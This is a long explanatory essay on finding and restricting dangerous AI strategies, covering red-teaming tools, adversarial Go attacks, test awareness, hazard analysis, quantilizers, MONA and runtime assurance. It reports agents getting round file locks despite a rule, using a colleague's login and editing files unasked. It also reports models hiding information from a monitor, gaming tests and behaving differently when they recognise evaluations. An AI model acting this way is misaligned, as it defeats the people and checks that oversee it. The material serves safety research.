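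Engineers can narrow the gap between a simulator and a real machine when they can run the two side by side. Festor and colleagues note that no high-performance simulator exists for sepsis. *Trajectory Inspection* proposes that doctors look through simulated cases for implausible recoveries, which they can still do without one. This can expose a bad simulator, but one that produces plausible cases may still be wrong.

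Pessimistic methods avoid relying on an estimate where the data are thin. In a simple form, the system ranks each action by

estimated value − k × typical error of the estimate,

where k sets the degree of caution. In the earlier example of familiar and untried plans, the best-looking familiar plan (0.31, with a typical error of 0.2) overtakes the best-looking untried one (2.47, with a typical error of 1) once k is above 2.7. Conservative Q-learning, which Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) apply to steroid doses in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, builds the caution into training. It pushes down the estimated value of actions in general and pushes it back up for those that appear in the records.

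These methods depend on the system recognizing where its evidence is weak. They also avoid untried actions instead of estimating their effects, so an excellent new treatment ranks as low as a terrible one. Gottesman and colleagues accept this limitation. They advise researchers to consider only actions with enough data and only strategies close to what doctors already do, and they don't expect an algorithm to discover a superb treatment in records of patients who never received it.

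### Trying it in stages

The remaining option is to take the action on a small scale, watch what happens, and expand if it goes well. A hospital might start in shadow mode, then let doctors see the advice for a few patients, then extend it to one ward and finally to several hospitals. This doesn't require a model of the disease, but it assumes that harm will show up before the next stage begins, that people can stop in time, and that the small trial resembles the full-scale version.

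This approach suits the question of when to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor that doctors add when the first is not enough. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, review OVISS, in which Kalimouttou and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on the records of more than 14,000 patients. The learned strategy was to start vasopressin earlier than doctors did. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that the strategy added it at a median dose of the first drug of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 in practice.

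OVISS projected that this would cut the odds of death by 19%. Murray and colleagues treat the figure with caution because randomised trials of drugs of this type found a reduction in risk of only about 5%, which could be due to chance. An unrecorded factor could account for the entire projected benefit if it was associated with a 46% relative difference in both the likelihood of treatment and the likelihood of death. The records didn't show, for instance, whether patients got the right antibiotics.

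A randomised trial can deal with such factors without anyone having to list them. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a trial at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital alternates between adding vasopressin early, at a dose of 0.1, and late, at 0.4, and the researchers compare deaths within 28 days. The trial will provide direct evidence on whether starting vasopressin earlier helps, but it doesn't test the strategy that OVISS learned.

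Trial results are often disappointing. The review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* includes a study in which Scott and colleagues switched on a septic-shock alert at different sites in a random order. The main measure of early treatment was 39.0% in one condition and 38.9% in the other. Trials also have to be large. Reliably detecting a fall in the death rate from 20% to 18% takes about 12,000 patients, or more if whole hospitals take turns using the intervention.

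Staged trials suit decisions that come up often, affect few people at a time and produce results quickly, such as drug doses, delivery routes, building heating and website layouts. An individual patient's death is irreversible, but a hospital can stop a trial after a few bad outcomes and treat the next patient differently. Trials are less informative when the danger appears only at full scale. The trading program that was stable alone but unstable alongside a copy of itself would have passed the first stage of a trial. Even the first stage may be impossible to undo if it involves something that spreads by itself, such as a live engineered virus.

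A nuclear crisis meets almost none of these conditions. Crises between nuclear powers are rare and differ from each other, and a first small trial of a new strategy could end in the war it was meant to prevent. Trying the strategy in a minor dispute would be safer, but an opponent with little at stake may respond differently from one who fears for the country's survival. The records don't help either, because nobody has ever fired a nuclear weapon at a country able to fire back, so they have no overlap with any strategy that does so. Analysts are left with extrapolation, models of the opponent's reasoning, and the war games that Wiener distrusted.

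A military could still run a system in shadow mode through a real crisis. Its officers would learn how often the system's advice differed from their decisions, and they might catch some obvious blunders, but they wouldn't learn how the other side would have responded to recommended actions they didn't take.

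## Searching for dangerous strategies before deployment

Developers can look for a system's dangerous strategies before anyone relies on it, even for settings such as nuclear war, where a small real-world trial is impossible. They can assemble a human red team, a group of people who deliberately try to make the system misbehave. Red teams are resourceful, but they work slowly and mostly test what occurs to them. For example, a tester who never thought of cancelling a stranger's gym booking would not check whether an agent might do it. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), which introduces an open-source testing tool of the same name, adds that models could misbehave in far more ways than researchers can test by hand. Developers therefore also use AI models to search for failures.

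### Auditing one model with another

Petri uses three models. An auditor plays the user and simulates tools for the target, which is the model under test, and a judge scores the conversation on measures such as deception of the user, 36 in all. Researchers give the auditor a seed, a short instruction that describes a scenario. In one seed, an AI system at a hospital discovers that managers monitor the cost of its advice and that it could switch the monitoring off. For Petri's launch, the team ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

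The auditor can rewind a conversation and try a different approach, so it can find routes that a fixed list of questions would miss. But the developers found that 2025 models weren't very good at inventing strategies from scratch. The models were better at turning one seed idea into many variants, so people still had to supply the original ideas.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) studies how often programming agents do more than their users want. It adapts Petri to start from real work. Its method has five steps.

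1. The testers convert recorded sessions between people and programming agents into a common format. Lim and Neo used 100 sessions from a public collection.
2. They write a seed that names one behaviour and a situation that might bring it out.
3. A language model chooses a natural point at which to cut each session.
4. The auditor continues from the cut, writing the user's messages and the computer's responses. The target replies as the agent, for at most three exchanges.
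5. A judge reads the whole session but scores only what the target did after the cut.

With three seeds, three targets and 100 sessions, this made 900 audits.

| Behaviour | Audits in which it occurred, out of 100 per model | Model with the highest count |
|---|---|---|
| Using a colleague's login | 1 to 6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Changing files when the user only asked questions | 6 to 31 | Kimi K3 |
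| Getting round a lock on a file | 87 to 94 | GPT-5.6 Terra |

The situation mattered much more than the model. With 100 audits per model, the gaps in the first and third rows could be due to chance, though Kimi K3's lead in the second is clearer.

An agent might reasonably think a locked file is a fault, so Lim and Neo repeated those audits with a written project rule against changing read-only files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro completely stopped bypassing the lock, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 audits. In one of those 13, Kimi K3 acknowledged the rule and concluded, "I need to work around it."

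The seeds specified the behaviour but not the method. One agent changed the file's permissions, another copied the contents to a new file and deleted the original, and Kimi K3 tried six workarounds in a single run. An audit like this can therefore reveal new methods for a kind of behaviour people already suspect, but is unlikely to reveal a kind nobody has thought of.

The counts also depend on the auditor and the judge, which were the same DeepSeek model. In some audits, the target never came across the colleague's login, so a low count doesn't show that it would have left the login alone. A person checked 30 of the judge's verdicts and disagreed with three of the ten that concerned questions. In all three, the agent had changed only comments or documents, which the person didn't count. Excluding such edits would leave about 55% of the flagged cases in that row.

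### Rewarding variety

A search that keeps only the highest-scoring attacks may find the same weakness over and over. If one kind of attack works 90% of the time and another 40%, the search will produce many variants of the first and drop the second. If the developer then fixes the weakness behind the first, the model will still be vulnerable to the second. Quality-diversity search avoids this by keeping the highest-scoring attack of each kind. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) applies it to adversarial prompts, messages that lead a model to give unsafe answers.

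*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a search that stores prompts in a grid, with risk categories such as cybercrime along one side and styles of attack along the other. In each round, the program picks a stored prompt and a cell, rewrites the prompt to fit that cell, and sends it to the target. The new prompt replaces the one already in the cell if it works better. A prompt that works for criminal planning may need only small changes to work for cybercrime, so a success in one cell helps fill others.

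A successor, *RainbowPlus* (2025), keeps several prompts per cell and produced 10,418 distinct prompts against one model, compared with 100 for the original method. The variety of attacks may not have grown in proportion, because people still choose the categories and there is no cell for a strategy that fits none of them.

The first version of Rainbow Teaming ended up exploiting errors in its own evaluator, a form of specification gaming. The search favoured prompts whose answers from the target were rated most likely to be unsafe by a classifier. Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on the project, told Dharna and colleagues that some rewritten prompts were so unlike ordinary text that they confused the classifier as well as the target. The classifier began labelling safe answers as unsafe, and the grid filled with prompts that didn't work. Since each cell kept only its highest-scoring prompt,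 these could also replace prompts that did work. The team replaced the classifier with a judge that compares answers instead of scoring them, which Samvelyan says was harder to fool.

Similarly, a search's results can look more varied than they are. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system in which one language model writes programming puzzles and another labels the skills each puzzle requires. The first model started adding comments that listed skills the code didn't use, and the second model copied them into its labels, so a collection of simple puzzles looked very diverse. The team fixed this by showing the second model only the code. A large number of successful attacks or filled cells is therefore weak evidence until people have read a sample of them.

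### What a clean record allows

Suppose that a search or a long series of tests finds nothing. If a system fails with probability p each time, independently, its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make this chance less than 5%. The upper bound is therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 300 tests, this is about 1%.

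| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit, and the true failure rate may be zero. But where a single failure is unacceptable, even the bound in the last row is too high. A system that fails once in a million uses on average has a 63% chance of at least one failure in a million uses. Showing with the same confidence that this chance is below 5% would take about 58 million tests without a failure.

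The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and are independent, which AISI's runs were not. Running the same 300 scenarios 100 times each would produce 30,000 results but little evidence about any other scenario.

### Forecasting from near misses

A single pass-or-fail test will probably not distinguish a query that produces a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts from one that never does. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the probability that each test query will produce a particular bad output, either by sampling many answers to the same query or, with less computation, by using the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words.

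Most of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few worst queries, and a larger deployment will include worse ones. Jones and colleagues convert each query's probability p into a score,

score = −log(−log p),

and take the ten highest. They fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, then extend the line to larger numbers of queries. In effect, −log p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

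In the following invented example, each tenfold increase multiplies −log p by two thirds.

| Number of queries | Chance that the worst one produces the bad output | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 million | about 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong, but the rising probabilities would still be a warning sign.

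The team tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across a wider range of query-set sizes, it was that close 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the queries instead of the ten worst, was too low 72% of the time. Even being within a factor of ten leaves a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean a true probability anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

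The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off. Its average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But a model's answer to such a question may not match what it would do as an agent.

Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, and that nobody adapts their queries to the model's weaknesses. They also have to specify the bad output in advance, so their method can predict how often a known kind of failure will occur but can't discover a new kind. A search can discover new kinds, but it may find failures too rare to matter in practice or miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

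### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The assumption that nobody adapts fails badly in Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. The first attacker beat a version of KataGo that played without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The team then barred KataGo from passing when a pass could still affect the result, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

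Researchers trained a second attacker against the improved version of KataGo. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, or search simulations, before each move. KataGo is much stronger than any human player at that setting. With 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. It usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring.

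The attacker loses to amateur Go players. But a Go expert on the team learned its strategy from its games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot online.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals had used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Self-play removes a weakness only if the program's own games expose it, and nothing steers a copy that misjudges rings toward making one. People who study with KataGo usually try to play well, which probably keeps them away from such odd positions too. Suppose the ring appears in one ordinary game in a million. Then 3,000 such games would have only a 0.3% chance of including it, but an opponent who aims for it can produce it in most games.

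A professional's near-certainty of losing to KataGo therefore applies only to normal play, and years of strong average play had not revealed the exception.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developer had added positions from the attacks to the program's training. For the second, the team ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. For the third, the team built a new Go program with a transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's. The next table shows how attackers trained against each defence performed when the defender used 65,536 visits.

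| Defence | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

The first two defences worked well against the attacks the programs had trained against, but not against new variations. Most of the successful attacks still used a ring, with a different shape or different stones inside it. A novice can easily learn to defend against all of them. One attacker instead found a way to make KataGo needlessly give away two stones, and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

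The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one newly trained attacker won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. In their nine rounds, though, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

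These attackers could practise against a fixed copy of their opponent for as long as they liked, which many real attackers can't do. But defence is easier in Go than in most settings, because the rules are fixed and the choice of moves is limited. A military planning system would face an enemy with strong reasons to look for such weaknesses and far more ways to create an unusual situation.

### Models that recognise tests

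A test is also misleading if a system behaves differently because it is being tested. This doesn't require much intelligence. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2001 experiment with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The researchers tested each new mutant separately and discarded any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying themselves until the test was over.

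Language models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude models often mistake harmful situations for evaluations. In real use, a model that mistakes an emergency for a test may treat it less seriously. In its 2025 results, Anthropic thought Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores for behaviour such as self-preservation were probably slightly too low because the model had recognised some of the more extreme scenarios as artificial. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios and measures to make scenarios more realistic.

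Lim and Neo also tried to solve this problem, by continuing audits from real sessions. A judge compared each audit with a real session and picked the more realistic one. It picked the audit 42% of the time, almost the same as the 43% for the real sessions from which the audits continued, and higher than the 29% for scenarios that Petri built from scratch. The target wrote that it might be in a test in 5 of the 900 audits, and it never said so with certainty. The same check flagged 1 of 100 real sessions.

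These figures cover only what the models wrote, and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. The realism comparison also used only ten of the source sessions.

A clean test record can be much less informative if the system recognises even some of the tests. Suppose a system fails in 1% of real uses, but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. It would fail only 0.1% of tests. Its chance of passing 300 in a row would be about 74%, compared with 5% if it recognised none of them. If it passed, the testers would wrongly conclude that a 1% failure rate was unlikely.

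### Working backwards from unacceptable losses

The methods so far look for ways a system might misbehave. Hazard analysis instead starts from the losses people want to prevent and works backwards to the conditions that could cause them. According to *From Silos to Systems* (2024), one such method, *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), grew out of an accident model that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s. Leveson and Thomas developed the method, and several safety-critical industries adopted it.

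In STPA, analysts first identify the losses and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and receives information. For each command, they ask how it could be unsafe, then look for possible causes and set requirements to prevent them.

Suppose software controls a pump that gives a vasopressor to a patient with sepsis. The loss is the patient's death or lasting injury from the treatment, and the hazard is blood pressure that is far too high or too low. The software sets the dose, the pump delivers it, and a sensor reports the patient's blood pressure to the software. A nurse can take over at any time. The software's main command is to change the dose, and this command could be unsafe in four ways.

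| How the command goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The software doesn't give it | Blood pressure falls dangerously and the dose stays the same |
| The software gives it when it shouldn't | The dose rises although blood pressure is already high |
| It comes at the wrong time | A second increase comes before the first has taken effect |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | A high dose continues after the patient has recovered |

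In the second case, the sensor may have slipped and be giving a falsely low reading, or the software may have learned a strategy that scored well in a simulator but is wrong for this patient. The analysts could require the pump to refuse any dose above a fixed maximum and any increase faster than a set rate. They could also require an alarm if two sensors disagree. The limits on the pump apply whatever led the software to issue the command, so the analysts don't have to list its possible strategies.

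In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA, a structured method of hazard analysis, to a published safety argument for an AI system. He found that it could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss, and recommended it as a supplement to existing tests. He also noted that the leading AI companies had not described any such structured method in detail.

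The analysis can miss dangerous strategies if its list of losses or its diagram of the system is incomplete. Suppose the pump calculates its maximum dose from the patient's weight, and the software can edit the hospital's records. The software could raise the maximum by changing the recorded weight, without sending a forbidden command. OpenAI's agents likewise reached Hugging Face through connections that OpenAI had not intended them to have. *From Silos to Systems* argues that STPA needs adapting for AI because an AI system's capabilities can be probabilistic and spread across many parts of a product.

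Hazard analysis can also help testers choose a better target for a search. Wang and colleagues rewarded their attacker for beating KataGo, without telling it to look for rings. Testers could similarly reward a program for any sequence of readings and commands that gives a simulated patient too much of the drug. They would have to specify this loss, but not the strategy that leads to it. The program might then find the strategy that uses the patient's recorded weight, if the simulation included the hospital's records.

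## Restricting a system to safer strategies, and the cost

Testing protects people only from the dangerous strategies that testers find. Developers can also restrict a system so that it is less likely to use the ones nobody has found. The main methods differ in what they restrict and what they require from people.

| Method | What it restricts | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, or a penalty for unusual actions | Departures from human behaviour | A good record of what people do |
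| MONA | Plans that take several steps | An overseer's judgement of each step |
| Runtime assurance | Entry into dangerous situations | A definition of those situations and a safe fallback |

Researchers have also tried teaching a system's ideas to people, who could then judge more of its strategies for themselves.

### Choosing from the best of what people do

A quantilizer is a decision rule that picks an action at random from the best-scoring fraction of the actions people would take. Jessica Taylor proposed it while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, gives the example of an AI that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

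Let D(*a*) be the probability that people take action *a*. The quantilizer ranks actions by how well they score on the objective and keeps the best ones until their human probabilities add up to q. It then picks among these in proportion to how often people choose them. Dividing by q makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the quantilizer takes each action it has kept with probability D(*a*)/q and never takes the others. If h(*a*) is the expected harm from an action, and is never negative, then

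Σ Q(*a*) h(*a*) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(*a*) h(*a*),

where Q(*a*) is the probability that the quantilizer takes the action. In words, its expected harm is at most 1/q times the harm that people would cause. If people cause a disaster in 1 of every 100,000 decisions and q is 0.01, the quantilizer causes one in at most 1 of every 1,000.

This bound holds even if nobody can list or recognise the disastrous actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to taking a random apple from a large heap containing one rotten apple. Someone who instead searched for the best apple by a faulty standard might end up choosing only among bad ones.

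But the rule limits brilliant actions in the same way, because it depends only on an action's score and how rare the action is among people. If people would play Move 37 with probability 0.0001, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would play it at most 1% of the time, even if it scored higher than every other move. The quantilizer would play it every time only if q were 0.0001 or lower, which would raise the bound on disasters from 1 in 1,000 to at least 1 in 10.

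A simple way to get the same bound is to sample 100 actions from a model that imitates people and take the one that scores best. An action *a* can be chosen only if it is among those 100, which happens with probability at most 100 × D(*a*). This may not appeal much to developers, and a forum discussion, *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, argues that quantilizing a generative model improves its choices only slightly for the computing it takes, and that a bigger model trained for longer would probably do better.

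Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tested quantilization on three tasks with flawed rewards. A car was meant to cross a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Systems that maximised the reward exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and quantilizers always did better than they did on the intended measure. Imitating human play did somewhat better still in the car and pinball tasks, even though pinball was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee for quantilizers. A quantilizer clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01.

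The theory holds only if the objective's errors mostly make actions look better than they are. Suppose half of people's actions have an unmeasured benefit of 10 and the other half an unmeasured harm of 10. The average is 0, which looks safe, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep only the harmful half.

### Penalties for unusual behaviour

Developers more often let a system choose freely but subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model, as Meta did with Diplodocus. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, wrote that all leading language models of the time used such a penalty. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

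KL = Σ p(*a*) log₂ [p(*a*) / D(*a*)],

where p(*a*) is the probability that the system takes the action and D(*a*) is the reference model's probability. Always playing a move that people would play with probability 0.0001 costs 13.3 bits.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 diverges from human behaviour by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A system restricted only by a 6.6-bit limit on divergence has much more freedom, because it can concentrate its divergence on one action. It could play Move 37 about 57% of the time. It could also take a disastrous action that people take once in 100,000 decisions about 46% of the time, compared with at most 0.1% for the quantilizer. Keeping the disaster to 0.1% would require a limit of about 0.005 bits, and a system that close to human behaviour would choose differently from people in at most about 4% of cases.

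Another weakness, Cohen and colleagues point out, is that the reference model is usually an imitation learned from data, and a good imitator is uncertain what people would do in a new situation. Suppose the people it learned from would never sell their customers' records, but after some unprecedented event the imitator assigns a 1% probability to selling them. A system that then always sells the records gets a penalty of only 6.6 bits, although the penalty would be infinite if it were measured against the real people. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could also sell them every time, because it can make an action up to 1/q = 100 times as likely as it is under the reference model.

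They prove that for an ideal imitator, this kind of opening appears whenever something simple and unprecedented happens. More training data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because such events keep occurring. The ideal imitator is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run, so they also trained a system against a real language model, Mixtral. The system exploited Mixtral's uncertainty as they had predicted, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, but nobody yet has a practical version to test.

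Human data can also be too unsafe to imitate or too scarce to show that it is safe. If people cause disasters in 1% of decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an upper bound of 100% on its own disaster rate, so the bound gives no protection. Showing with 95% confidence that people cause disasters in fewer than 1 in 100,000 decisions would take about 300,000 comparable decisions without a disaster. A hospital might have that many records, but nobody has that many for crises between nuclear powers.

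Repeated choices weaken the protection further. If each decision independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 decisions is 63%, compared with about 1% for people. Some disasters also require a particular series of ordinary-looking steps. A quantilizer that chooses each of ten steps separately, with q = 0.01, can make such a series up to 100¹⁰ times as likely as it is among people. Designers can restore the original bound by applying the rule once, to whole plans, but this requires records of whole human plans. The AI Alignment Forum post *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* works out a version for sequences of decisions in a fully specified environment with a finite number of states.

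### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, restrict how a system learns plans instead of how unusual its actions are. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it, so a system can learn to set up a trick in one step and collect on it later. MONA trains each action only on

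reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, and it must not depend on what actually happens. The system can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Suppose that thorough and trivial tests each earn 0.9 for being correct, but the code later scores 0.5 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the trivial ones. Ordinary training uses the combined score, which is 1.4 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA trains the first step using only the 0.9 that either kind of test earns, so the system has no reason to make the tests easy. The real results followed this pattern. Ordinary training led to tests that were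 correct but far too simple, and to code that scored well on them but badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA system earned less reward in training but wrote better code. The experiment is somewhat artificial because the team told the model to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement through training.

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The team had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The monitor, which looked for mentions of nationality, did not detect this. With MONA, changing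 the nationality made no difference to the decisions, and the model scored about as well as is possible without knowing it.

The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a hidden code, but not that the monitor's penalty caused it. Farquhar and colleagues present the result as a model learning to evade a monitor. However, in one run they accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it. They think the model was probably reluctant to mention nationality before training began.

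The third experiment used a small grid on which an agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game after the first box went in, but the agent could block the camera's view with one box and then push both in. An agent that looked only one step ahead, guided by approval, never blocked the camera. The further ahead the training let agents plan, the more often they blocked it. When the team made the approval less accurate, agents needed to plan further ahead to do the task well.

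The method fails if the overseer judges steps by their results. In the loan task, the team tried basing approval of each summary on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from it. The system went back to hiding the nationality because this improved the copy's decisions.

MONA also doesn't prevent single-step tricks. In the programming task, a system could look up each test's expected answer and write code that prints it. Designers therefore have to keep each step too small to do unacceptable harm by itself, which the team admits may be a severe constraint for very capable systems. The team also concedes that Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, because the move's value depended on foresight that surprised people. An overseer who thought the move was a mistake would not have approved it.

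### Taking over at a boundary

Runtime assurance lets a system use any strategy until the system comes close to a dangerous state. In the standard design, the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller runs the system during normal operation, though nobody has fully verified that controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a monitor that checks for "predetermined safety boundary violations" and a backup controller that always has a safe response ready. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), the backup is simple enough to verify and takes control when the system approaches an unsafe region.

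Suppose a vehicle is driving towards a wall at 20 metres a second, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres a second every second. It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the vehicle covers another 2 metres between checks, so the backup has to brake once the wall is within 42 metres. Engineers need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the brakes, however strange the main controller's strategy is. But on ice, the brakes might slow the vehicle by only 2 metres a second every second. Stopping would then take 100 metres, so braking at 42 metres would no longer guarantee that the vehicle stops before the wall.

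Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, used checks while the system runs instead of verifying the backup in advance. In their case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. A limit like this could suit the AI pilot that beat Banger, because the AI could still make head-on attacks if it kept enough room to break away, whereas a quantilizer based on human pilots would hardly ever attempt one.

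So runtime assurance can preserve more of a system's brilliant strategies than the other methods, but it causes some unnecessary interruptions. *Synergistic Simplex* mentions a design that reduces these interruptions by letting the safe controller pass limited information to the main one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends using runtime assurance alongside testing and verification, since neither can guarantee that a system will behave only in ways people anticipated.

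The method works only if engineers can define the dangerous states and measure how close the system is to them. This is fairly easy for collisions. The gym's supplier could have blocked anyone from cancelling another member's booking, but only if it had foreseen that danger. In a nuclear crisis, one of the most dangerous states is the other side believing that an attack is coming, and no sensor measures that belief. There may also be no safe fallback, because waiting could be as dangerous as acting.

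### Teaching the machine's ideas to people

People could allow more of a system's strategies if they understood them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract new ideas from DeepMind's AlphaZero and teach them to chess grandmasters. The program had learned chess entirely by self-play, but an earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had found many human chess concepts in its network, which gave reason to expect some common ground.

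AlphaZero's network represents each position as a list of numbers, z. The team compared the line of play that the program preferred with lines it had considered and rejected, and looked for a set of weights v, mostly zeros, such that

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every move compared. Each such v stands for something that the program's plan increases, and reversing the inequality finds things that it avoids. The team then kept only concepts that passed two tests. Another program had to get better at similar positions after training on examples of the concept, and the concept had to contain information present in AlphaZero's games but absent from human ones.

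Four grandmasters each solved puzzles based on three or four of these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

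The players' combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. A rise this large would rarely happen by chance if the puzzles were independent, but puzzles on the same concept are related, and the second set may have been easier. The study also had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues first wrote that the results "show" an improvement, but changed this to "suggest" in the journal version (2025).

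In one concept, AlphaZero improves its own pieces while restricting the opponent's, sometimes by ignoring the usual principles. One grandmaster found none of the four plans at first and two afterwards. In another concept, AlphaZero plays for space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected its move in a later one. Players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, perhaps because they trusted familiar strategies more.

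Experts can learn some ideas from a machine, but some of the world's best players missed more than half of the moves even after studying them. Chess also makes this kind of teaching unusually easy, because AlphaZero's objective is exactly right and a strong program can show why a move works by playing out the consequences.

### When checking is easier than inventing

The grandmasters often understood plans they had failed to find. One had developed a bishop in the natural way, and when he saw AlphaZero's alternative he called it "clever" and explained how it provoked a weakness. Farquhar and colleagues rely on the same difference between understanding a plan and finding one when they consider who should oversee MONA. The safest overseer would approve only steps that fit a plan they could carry out themselves, but this rules out many steps. The researchers prefer an overseer who judges whether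 a step looks useful, because evaluating a plan is usually easier than generating and executing one.

Checking the factors of 8,633 is likewise much easier than finding them, and any plan with a clear, quick test of success has this advantage.

The advantage shrinks when a plan has to work against an opponent. Confirming that a chess plan wins means finding an answer to every possible reply. With about 35 legal replies at each turn, a plan that covers three of the opponent's turns has about 43,000 (35³) lines to check, although a good player can dismiss most of them. Safety is similarly hard to check, because showing that a plan harms nobody means considering all of its effects, while a single success is enough to show that it can work.

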